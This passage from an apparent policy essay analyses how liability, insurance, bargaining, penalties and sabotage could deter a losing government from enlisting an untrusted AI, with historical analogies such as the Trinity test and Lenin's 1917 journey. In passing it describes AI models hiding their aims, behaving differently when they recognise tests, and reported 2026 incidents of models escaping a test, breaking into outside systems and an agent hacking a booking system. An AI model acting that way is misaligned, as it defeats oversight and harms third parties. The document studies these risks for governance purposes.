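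The limit is hard to explain as a careful weighing of losses. If the bomb had raised the chance of beating Germany by 50 percentage points, a limit of three in a million would imply that a Nazi victory was only as bad as about 14,000 deaths. Compton cannot have thought so. He may have been counting all the people who would never be born, or he may simply have used the number to express a feeling that the risk had to be tiny.

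Few people took part in the decision to go ahead, and the rest of the world had no say, although some of the physicists had taken its survival seriously. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had gone on worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. At the test site, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the flash last longer than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, told The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth.

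Accounts differ on how seriously the physicists took the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 interview. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down the earlier concern. Wellerstein doesn't fully accept Ellsberg's case that the physicists were more worried than they later admitted, but he thinks it shows that they could not dismiss the question so easily at the time. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

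Ignorance was still a danger, because a calculation can contain mistakes that nobody notices. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that when a calculated risk is extremely small, the chance that the calculation is wrong often matters more than the risk it gives. Suppose that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that such a mistake would leave a 1 in 100 chance of ignition. The risk is then at least ten in a million, more than three times Compton's reported limit, even if the calculation puts it at zero.

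In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the public anger helped bring about later limits on nuclear testing. The designers harmed outsiders because they misunderstood their weapon, though more concern for the islanders might have led them to set wider safety margins.

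Fear of the enemy explains much of the wartime hurry. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer decided to press ahead because German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for practical reasons, and quotes a remark that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the fear that had justified the risk was out of date by the time of the test in July, but the project continued with Japan as the remaining enemy.

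A cabinet could make the same error about its neighbour's AI, but it would have much more trouble checking the danger as the physicists did. The physicists could set an upper limit on the risk by assuming the worst about a few well-understood physical processes. No comparable calculation exists for the aims of an untrusted AI, so the cabinet's evaluators could only guess.

### Germany and Lenin in 1917

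In the spring of 1917, Germany was fighting Russia in the east and Britain and France in the west, while a naval blockade left its people hungry. The tsar had fallen in March, but Russia's new Provisional Government kept fighting. Vladimir Lenin, the exiled Bolshevik leader, was living in Zurich. He wanted Russia to leave the war, and he wanted revolution throughout Europe, including in Germany.

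The German government let Lenin cross its territory by train with about thirty other exiles. They left Zurich on 9 April, three days after the United States had declared war on Germany, and Lenin reached Petrograd a week later. Germany also funded Bolshevik propaganda, though historians disagree about how much of the money reached the party. Winston Churchill later compared sending Lenin to Russia to sending "a plague bacillus".

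The gamble succeeded at first. The Bolsheviks seized power in November, agreed to a ceasefire in December, and signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. Russia gave up territory containing roughly a third of its population. Germany moved dozens of divisions to the west and attacked there that spring, but the attack failed, and Germany lost the war that November.

Outsiders suffered most of the harm. Britain and France lost their eastern ally and faced a stronger German attack. Estimates of the deaths in the Russian civil war commonly range from 7 to 12 million, mostly civilians who died of hunger or disease. Some outsiders gained, including the Finns, who became independent. Germany suffered part of the harm too. The new Soviet embassy in Berlin gave German revolutionaries money and pamphlets, and the German government expelled the embassy's staff only days before revolution overthrew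 the Kaiser. Military defeat and hunger probably contributed far more to his fall than the embassy's support for the revolutionaries.

It is uncertain how much of this the train journey caused. Lenin might have found another way home, and the Provisional Government was already weak. Other Russian exiles crossed Germany a few weeks later but did not take power in Russia. Blaming the German decision for every death in the civil war would greatly exaggerate its effect.

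All three explanations fit the German decision to some degree. German leaders were worse than indifferent to the Russian public, because they wanted disorder in Russia. They were also ignorant of the risk, since hardly anyone in Berlin could have expected the Bolsheviks to hold power for more than seventy years. And they feared defeat in a war on two fronts against enemies who had just gained a powerful ally. Erich Ludendorff, who had helped to direct the German war effort, wrote in his memoirs that Lenin's journey was justified on military grounds, but that the government should have made sure Germany was not dragged down along with Russia. Even in hindsight, he did not mention the harm to the Russian people.

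Germany's position nevertheless differed from that of a cabinet with an untrusted AI. Lenin had published his aims, so the Germans knew they were helping an enemy. They relied on a shared immediate goal, taking Russia out of the war. A cabinet cannot trust an AI's statement of its aims, and the AI might behave like a loyal ally for months while pursuing something else.

Lenin also worked in the enemy's country and had no access to the German army's communications. He was one man. The Provisional Government tried to arrest him in July 1917, and a would-be assassin shot him the following year. An AI could run many copies of itself at once and would operate inside the faction's own systems. The worst outcome was also less severe in Lenin's case, since even a disastrous revolution left most people alive and able to change their government later.

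Most importantly, Germany remained stronger than the man it had helped. When the Bolsheviks stalled at the peace talks in February 1918, the German army resumed its advance, and within two weeks the Bolsheviks had signed a peace treaty on harsher terms. A cabinet whose weapons and communications depended on its AI might have no way to force it to do anything.

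## Charging for the risk through liability and insurance

An indifferent cabinet accepts the AI because other people bear most of the loss from a catastrophe, so one way to correct the decision is to make the cabinet pay for that loss. Pigou's remedy for this kind of problem was a tax. Liability works through the courts, which order whoever causes a harm to pay damages to the victims.

Liability can also deter people from taking risks. Suppose a company expects to earn $3 million from an AI product that has a 1 percent chance of doing $500 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $5 million, so if the company would have to pay for it, it will keep the product off the market or make it safer. In the war example, a cabinet that had to pay in full for deaths abroad would accept a risk of up to 0.031 percent, compared with 5.1 percent if it paid nothing. Its limit would still be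 above the social threshold of 0.019 percent, because no court would make it compensate the rival for a failed conquest.

### When damages exceed what anyone can pay

A court can collect only what a defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full award "judgment proof". According to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

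One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. The plant would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $5 million, but the company expects to pay only $100,000. If the plant is $1 million cheaper than a coal-fired one, the company builds it.

The company will also spend too little on safety. Suppose an $80,000 device would halve the chance of an accident, sparing the public $2.5 million in expected damage. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the accidents it causes, however careful it was. The device would then save the company only $50,000, so the company would not buy it. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the device, buying it removes the company's whole expected payment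 of $100,000, so the company buys it. Shavell shows that negligence can make a company with too few assets to cover the damage take proper care where strict liability would not. But if this company had less than $80 million in assets, it would not buy the device under either rule.

Negligence has a different weakness, which the law professor Gabriel Weil describes in *Your AI Breaks It?* After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In the same way, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know that the safeguards may fail. Weil therefore wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that people are already liable for the harm however careful they were. Ketan Ramakrishnan,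 another legal scholar, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible claim in the common law.

Neither rule works for a catastrophe. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Weil points out that even an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. At $10 million per life, the damages would come to $10 trillion. A company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to care whether the AI kills 1 million people or 8 billion.

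### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. In his example, an AI running a drug trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The patients can sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the AI will deceive people in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. The court would therefore add punitive damages for the risk that such an AI could have done something far worse.

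To calculate this charge, suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of $1 quadrillion, which is 100 million deaths at $10 million each. The expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller, related accident after which the victims can sue. To make the developer expect to pay $1 billion, the court must award $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, because 1 percent of $100 billion is $1 billion. In general, the punitive award should equal the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe and divided by the probability of the smaller accident.

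The award depends heavily on how much more likely the smaller accident, which serves as a warning, is than the catastrophe. In this example, it is 10,000 times as likely. If it were only ten times as likely, the court would have to award $100 trillion, not far below the world's annual output. Weil writes that if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover losses up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks, and Weil suggests that governments may then have to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

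American courts could not make such an award today. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's own loss would rarely be constitutional. If the drug trial did $100 million of harm, an award of $100 billion would be 1,000 times the loss. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and wants to make them more widely available.

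An award too small to cover the whole risk may still deter developers. A developer with $50 billion in assets that would earn $200 million from a product should refuse to sell it if the sale carries more than a 0.4 percent chance of losing everything in court. This is true even if a catastrophe would cause a thousand times more damage than the developer could pay for, because the expected loss in court only has to exceed the expected earnings.

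### Do small accidents track catastrophic risk?

A developer can reduce its punitive damages by preventing small accidents while doing little to prevent the catastrophe they warn of. Suppose a $10 million filter would stop half of these accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The filter would save the developer $500 million in expected damages, but the world would get half as many warnings. A court could cancel the saving by doubling the award to $200 billion, but only if it knew about the filter and how rare such accidents had become at that company.

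Weil concedes that liability might lead companies to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The full award would apply if halving the accidents also halved the catastrophic risk, but it might shrink to a tenth if that risk fell by only 5 percent. The smaller award would give the developer less reason to buy a filter that does little about catastrophic risk, but the developer would also avoid paying for most of that risk.

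The rule is weakest against an AI that hides its aims. Weil notes that a model that better understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it saw a chance to escape human control. Such a model would cause few or no related accidents, so its developer would pay little. The losing cabinet faces a similar problem, because its AI often recognises when it is in a trial and may behave differently in the war.

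Some possible warnings have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes the breach but argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

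In one smaller case, an Australian asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, as Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

The person who lost the place could claim the price of a class. Under Weil's rule, the court would also have to decide how much such behaviour raises the chance of a catastrophe. If one expert puts the increase at one in a million and another at one in 100,000, the second estimate would justify ten times the damages. Weil favours liability partly because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a developer that expects to pay for actual harm will use that knowledge. That advantage is lost when the damages are for a harm that never happened, because they then depend on the court's estimate of the risk.

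Large penalties may also discourage developers from disclosing accidents. The public learned of the July breaches because the companies disclosed them, but a developer that expects to pay $100 billion for a related accident has a strong reason to conceal it. The next accident might therefore go unreported unless the law also punishes concealment and protects whistleblowers.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

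Insurance can increase the amount a court can collect. A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay only half of a $100 billion award, so it expects to pay only half of what the risk costs. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 billion, it would pay a fair premium of $1 billion, the whole expected loss, before releasing its model.

Few such companies would buy this insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance leads people to give up activities that aren't worth their risk, since they must pay for the expected harm. It also leads them to take proper care, as long as the insurer can see how careful they are and adjust the premium accordingly.

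If the insurer cannot see how careful a company is, compulsory insurance may make the activity more dangerous. A fully insured company risks none of its own money, and its premium stays the same however careless it is. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy. It might skip inspections it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk. The insurer can reduce this problem by making the company pay the first part of any claim.

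An insurer of advanced AI would have to judge how careful a developer has been from tests that the model may recognise as tests. It could check whether a laboratory has disconnected its training systems from the internet, but not easily whether a model has hidden aims. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Capabilities are probably easier to measure than aims, but such a rule would require the same insurance for a trustworthy model as for an equally capable treacherous one.

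A simpler rule is to require developers to own enough to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude people who should be allowed to take part in an activity. In an example from his 1986 paper, the operator of a chemical plant might be willing to pay for the plant's expected damage of $100,000 but not own the $2 million that such a rule might require. No developer owns enough to pay for the harm from an AI that might kill everyone, so the rule would exclude them all.

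Nuclear power faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when insurers thought the possible losses were too large and too hard to predict. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made private plant operators buy as much insurance as the market would sell and capped their liability for anything beyond it. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, explain that operators must now share more than $10 billion of costs beyond their individual policies. They don't have to set this money aside, so the industry carries a large uninsured risk.

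A cap on liability keeps an industry in business and gives victims a known source of money, but operators then do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can lead operators to take too much risk. They accept that a cap may be unavoidable for the largest catastrophes, provided a regulator deals with the risk of losses above it. Weil rejects a cap for AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes as well as compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for advanced AI.

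### Charging before anything goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues wrote about experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help scientists prepare for a pandemic, while opponents said it might cause one. The American government commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put numbers on some of the risks but described the benefits only in words, so officials could not calculate the net benefit.

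The paper proposes putting a price on the risk and adding it to the cost of the research. If an experiment costs $2 million and imposes $3 million of expected harm on the public, funders should compare it with other $5 million projects. Scientists would still judge its scientific value. The price could come from compulsory insurance, or a public body could estimate the risk and charge the laboratory for it.

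The public charge has an important advantage over a lawsuit, because nobody has to prove who caused the harm. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease spread from a research site at Pirbright in England through poorly maintained drains. The authorities could not recover damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid higher prices.

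Charging developers in advance also works for disasters that no courts would survive. The table shows what a developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay under each scheme for a one-in-a-million risk of a $1 quadrillion loss.

| Scheme | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary damages, if the courts survive | $50,000 |
| Damages capped at $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Punitive damages of $100 billion after a related accident with a 1% chance | $500 million |
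| The same, with full compulsory insurance | $1 billion |
| A public charge in advance | $1 billion |

The charge depends on the public body's estimate of the risk, and Farquhar and colleagues expect laboratories to press for a low estimate. Private insurers have a better reason to be accurate, since they lose money if they set premiums too low. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay the claim. An insurer competing for customers could therefore charge almost nothing to cover that risk.

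For the cabinet's AI, even a poor estimate of the risk might be good enough. A 1 percent risk of extinction, at $10 million per life, would mean a charge of about $800 trillion. At the same rate, the AI's help is worth about $25 trillion to the country, because it would spare the country an expected 2.5 million life-equivalents. A public body could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of thirty and still set a charge larger than the benefit. In practice the country could not pay either sum, so the charge would be equivalent to a ban.

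Farquhar and colleagues also worry that charging laboratories after an accident would discourage them from reporting accidents. They suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the price, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. This conflicts with Weil's proposal, which makes the developer pay only after an accident. A government that wanted both honest reporting and punitive damages might have to reduce the damages for developers that report promptly.

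### The law in December 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped victims prove their claims by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products remains, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. It treats AI and other software as products and imposes strict liability for defects, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must still prove that the product was defective and caused their loss.

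In the United States, most claims would rest on state law that judges developed for other kinds of accidents. The Trump administration prefers relying on this law to adding new safety rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the user should pay.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made large developers liable if they released a model that caused critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not make developers liable for the harm their models do. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill's sponsor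 summed up the change as "No liability". A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444* (2026), would go further in developers' favour by sparing them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Several proposals in Congress would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. Senator Josh Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under that standard, a careful developer would pay nothing for harm its model did. At the hearing Roll Call covered, law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to adopt strict liability. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability and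 cancel any contract that forces someone else to cover a developer's losses.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to charging for external costs, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules. Congress has not passed the Act, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Liability to third parties also doesn't solve the problem of a harm that no developer could pay for.

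### Developers, governments and armed factions

These laws apply mainly to companies. The company that offers its model to the losing cabinet may have offices, bank accounts and customers in other countries, where courts could seize its property. If it has $50 billion in assets and would earn $2 billion from the war contract, it should refuse when the chance of losing everything is above 4 percent. It might instead sell the cabinet only a restricted version that drafts plans for officers to carry out.

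A government at war can remove much of this pressure. It can promise to cover damages the company owes, as American law has allowed for unusually hazardous defence contracts since 1958. It may also be able to seize the model. Since 1988, American courts have protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government approved the design and the contractor warned it of known dangers. A company that told the cabinet about its evaluators' doubts might therefore be safer in court than one that kept quiet, even if the cabinet went ahead.

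Suing the government itself is much harder. The doctrine of *sovereign immunity* generally protects states from lawsuits in their own courts unless they consent, and from many lawsuits in other countries' courts. Italian courts ordered Germany to compensate victims of forced labour and massacres in the Second World War. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing the claims, even though nobody disputed that the crimes had happened. Other states can still respond with sanctions, but governments, not the victims, decide whether to impose them.

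Weil acknowledges that liability would probably deter governments less than companies, even if governments gave up their immunity, because officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and the ministers who chose the AI might have left office. A government close to defeat has even less to fear from a judgment. If it expects the neighbour to take its provinces and revenue anyway, it is judgment proof in much the same way as Shavell's electricity company.

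A rebel army usually has no immunity, but it may have nothing that a court can seize. Courts can sometimes punish its suppliers. In 2022 the French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to paying Islamic State and another armed group so that it could keep a Syrian factory running, and agreed to pay about $778 million. A developer with property abroad would have to consider similar penalties before helping a rebel army. The threat of penalties would do little to stop a rebel army from using a model that it had stolen or that was freely available to download.

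Shavell suggests the threat of prison when fines cannot deter an offender who has too little to lose. A law that made ministers personally answerable for enlisting an untrusted AI would at least reach the people who decide. It might work well on a minister who expects to retire safely after defeat, but would add little for one who already expects the neighbour to imprison or shoot him. If the AI wins the war, the minister's own government will probably still control the courts.

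## Using agreements and threats between rivals

Courts can do little to a government that is losing a war, but other countries can pay it, threaten it or attack its AI, and they have good reason to try. In the worked example of a country of 50 million people, accepting an AI with a 1 percent risk of causing extinction saves the country about 2.0 million life-equivalents, while everyone else loses about 80 million. Other countries could therefore give the government more than the AI is worth to it and still be much better off.

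### Paying a faction to refuse

The economist Ronald Coase thought private bargains of this kind could deal with many external costs. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he criticised the remedies that economists had drawn from Pigou's work for cases like the smoking factory, such as making the owner liable for the damage. He called the problem "reciprocal" because sparing the neighbours harms the owner. Since someone has to bear a loss, he thought the aim should be to avoid the larger one.

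In the earlier example, clean coal costs the owner an extra £100 a week and soot costs the neighbours £300. If the law lets the owner make smoke, the neighbours can offer him £200 a week to burn clean coal, and each side gains £100. If the law protects the neighbours, the owner would have to pay them at least £300 for permission to save £100, so he burns clean coal. The air is clean in both cases, and the law only determines who pays.

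One of Coase's cases was *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), which Essential Scholars (2023) retells. A London confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next door, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase observed that the doctor would have let the machinery run for any payment larger than the income he lost to the noise. If running it was worth more than that to the confectioner, the two could have made a deal after the ruling.

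The doctor could hear whether the machinery was running, and either man could have gone to court over a broken promise. The outsiders and the cabinet have neither advantage, and there are about 8 billion outsiders. At $10 million per life-equivalent, the cabinet's minimum price would be about $20 trillion, or roughly $2,500 from each outsider. Each outsider would gain far more than that in safety, but would gain just as much if somebody else paid.

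The largest countries might pay anyway. About seven countries have more than 200 million people, and each stands to lose over 2.0 million life-equivalents from the cabinet's AI, so it would gain even by paying the whole price alone. Each would still prefer that another country pay, and they might argue for longer than the ten weeks the front is expected to hold. Future generations cannot join the negotiation, though governments could borrow money on their behalf and leave them to repay it.

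Secrecy is a harder problem, because the outsiders would be paying the cabinet not to run the AI, and the cabinet could take the money and run it in a bunker. If the outsiders paid only after the war, the cabinet would have to trust them to pay once it had given up its best means of pressuring them.

Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that this difficulty is common in politics. People in power cannot bind their future actions, because no outside body can force them to keep a promise. A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this argument. Groups reached better outcomes when participants had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some of them could do so. A cabinet might commit itself by handing the model and its specialised chips to a neutral country, but it would have to persuade the payers that it had kept no copy.

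Paying a weak government trillions to refuse an untrusted AI would also give other weak governments a reason to acquire one.

### How large a penalty would deter a faction

Instead of paying for refusal, other states could punish acceptance. Suppose they detect acceptance with probability *r* and then impose a penalty *S*, which the faction suffers whatever else happens. Accepting now carries an extra expected loss of *rS*. The faction refuses if this is larger than its gain from the AI:

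*rS* > *qD* − *cC* − (1 − *c*)*q*′*D*

At a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the right-hand side is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.495, or about 2.0 million life-equivalents. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the penalty must exceed about 4.0 million, which is 80 percent of the country's loss from defeat. A trade embargo would rarely do that much harm. If the chance of detection is 90 percent, a penalty of 2.2 million would be enough, but at 10 percent it would have to be 20 million, four times as bad as defeat.

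Deterring a faction from using a safer AI takes a larger penalty, because the faction gains more from using it. At a 4 percent risk, the cabinet gains only about 0.5 million, and a penalty of about 1.0 million deters it if detection is 50 percent likely. At a 0.1 percent risk, the penalty must be about 4.9 million. Outsiders would still want to deter the AI's use at that risk, because it is well above the social threshold of 0.019 percent.

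A faction close to defeat is hard to deter because it gains more from the AI and has less to lose. In every row of the next table, the AI lowers the chance of defeat to 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The last column assumes that the worst other states can do is inflict the defeat that the AI would have prevented.

| Chance of defeat without the AI | Gain from accepting (millions) | Penalty needed if detection is 50% likely (millions) | Chance of detection needed if the penalty is defeat |
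|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 45% |
| 80% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 67% |
| 95% | 3.8 | 7.5 | 84% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 90% |

A government that is sure to lose would enlist the AI unless it was almost certain that others would find out and reverse its victory. Ministers who consider defeat as bad as catastrophe are even harder to deter. In the running example, with a 50 percent chance of detection, they would be deterred only if they expected a punishment about 98 percent as bad as death. A promise of safety after surrender might influence them more than any threat.

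Other states could collect a penalty more easily if the faction had handed over the money in advance. Tan proposes that anyone deploying advanced AI should first post a large deposit, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. In Tan's model of two competitors, if one expects its rival to deploy should it hold back itself, the loss that both would suffer in a catastrophe does not affect its decision about whether to go first. A loss that falls only on the deployer can restrain it, and so can a promise that the loser will share the winner's gains.

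Tan calculates that the deposit would have to equal both competitors' losses from catastrophe, and acknowledges that nobody could post that much. A smaller deposit would deter some deployments, but a competitor that expects to lose its independence might rationally forfeit the deposit.

A faction that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's is also harder to deter. Suppose the cabinet puts the extinction risk from its own AI at 1 percent and from its neighbour's at 3 percent, and believes that going first would stop the neighbour's AI from ever running. It then expects going first to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth 1.0 million life-equivalents to its own citizens. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to rise by 2.0 million life-equivalents to offset this expected benefit. Tan calls the effect a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size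 of the catastrophe that both sides fear.

### Responsibility under international law

International law gives other states some grounds for a penalty. In the best-known case, smoke from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada paid compensation, and in 1941 arbitrators ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another.

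The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, extended the idea to risk in 2001. Its draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and enlisting an untrusted AI fits that description. Under the articles, a government should authorise such an activity in advance, assess the danger, and notify the states it may affect. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, and a cabinet planning a surprise campaign would not want to notify other states.

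A separate set of articles the Commission adopted that year covers what happens after a state breaks its obligations. A government may sometimes plead necessity, but not if its action seriously damages an essential interest of other states or of the international community, so impending defeat would be a poor excuse for endangering everyone. Injured states may respond with countermeasures short of force, such as suspending a trade agreement. These must be proportionate to the injury, and lawyers would disagree about how large an injury is when it consists only of a 1 percent risk.

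Past payments for harm to other countries have been small. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, although a treaty had already made states strictly liable for damage by falling spacecraft. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, contaminated countries in western Europe brought no claim against the Soviet Union. Expecting a bill of that size would not change the decision of a side that might lose a war.

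### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states could disable a faction's AI rather than wait to punish the faction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers will do this if a rival tries to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the rival did not stop, a state would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres. Neither side tries to race ahead because each knows that its own project is vulnerable.

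States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's work on a bomb. Threats of sabotage are also more believable because the states making them would be acting in their own interest. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision, since they too would suffer from a loss of control.

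The threat of sabotage may nevertheless fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged. For example, suppose saboteurs have a 90 percent chance of disabling the losing cabinet's AI before it has helped or harmed anyone, which would leave the cabinet where it would have been if it had refused the AI. The cabinet's expected gain from accepting falls from 2.0 million life-equivalents to 0.2 million, but it is still a gain, so the cabinet should try unless the attempt itself has serious drawbacks.

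The same sabotage would cut the outsiders' expected loss from 80 million to 8 million. It can therefore protect them even if it deters nobody, provided it does not start a larger war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage threats can be useful against a determined rival. If other states say which methods they consider most dangerous, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones, and if it moves its computers into bunkers, it has less money for research. Both effects require the rival to see a difference between the dangerous method and the others, and a cabinet with one AI and ten weeks may not be able to choose another method.

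*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model and continue. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A threat of delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake, so its rival may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

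The saboteur can also be deterred. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also argue that AI progress has no single, unmistakable event that calls for a response, as a missile launch does, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks replies that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help would be visible enough to call for a response, and that this stage would probably last for months.

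In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage and threats will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60 percent chance that China then attacks American projects effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. These are one researcher's guesses, but he takes the idea seriously and still thinks it will probably not work.

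The debate concerns superpowers that train new models in enormous data centres, but the losing cabinet has a finished model, which needs far fewer computers to run and which engineers can copy to another site. The neighbour is already bombing whatever it can reach, so it has little left to threaten. A threat from a powerful bystander would carry more weight, because the bystander has not yet attacked.

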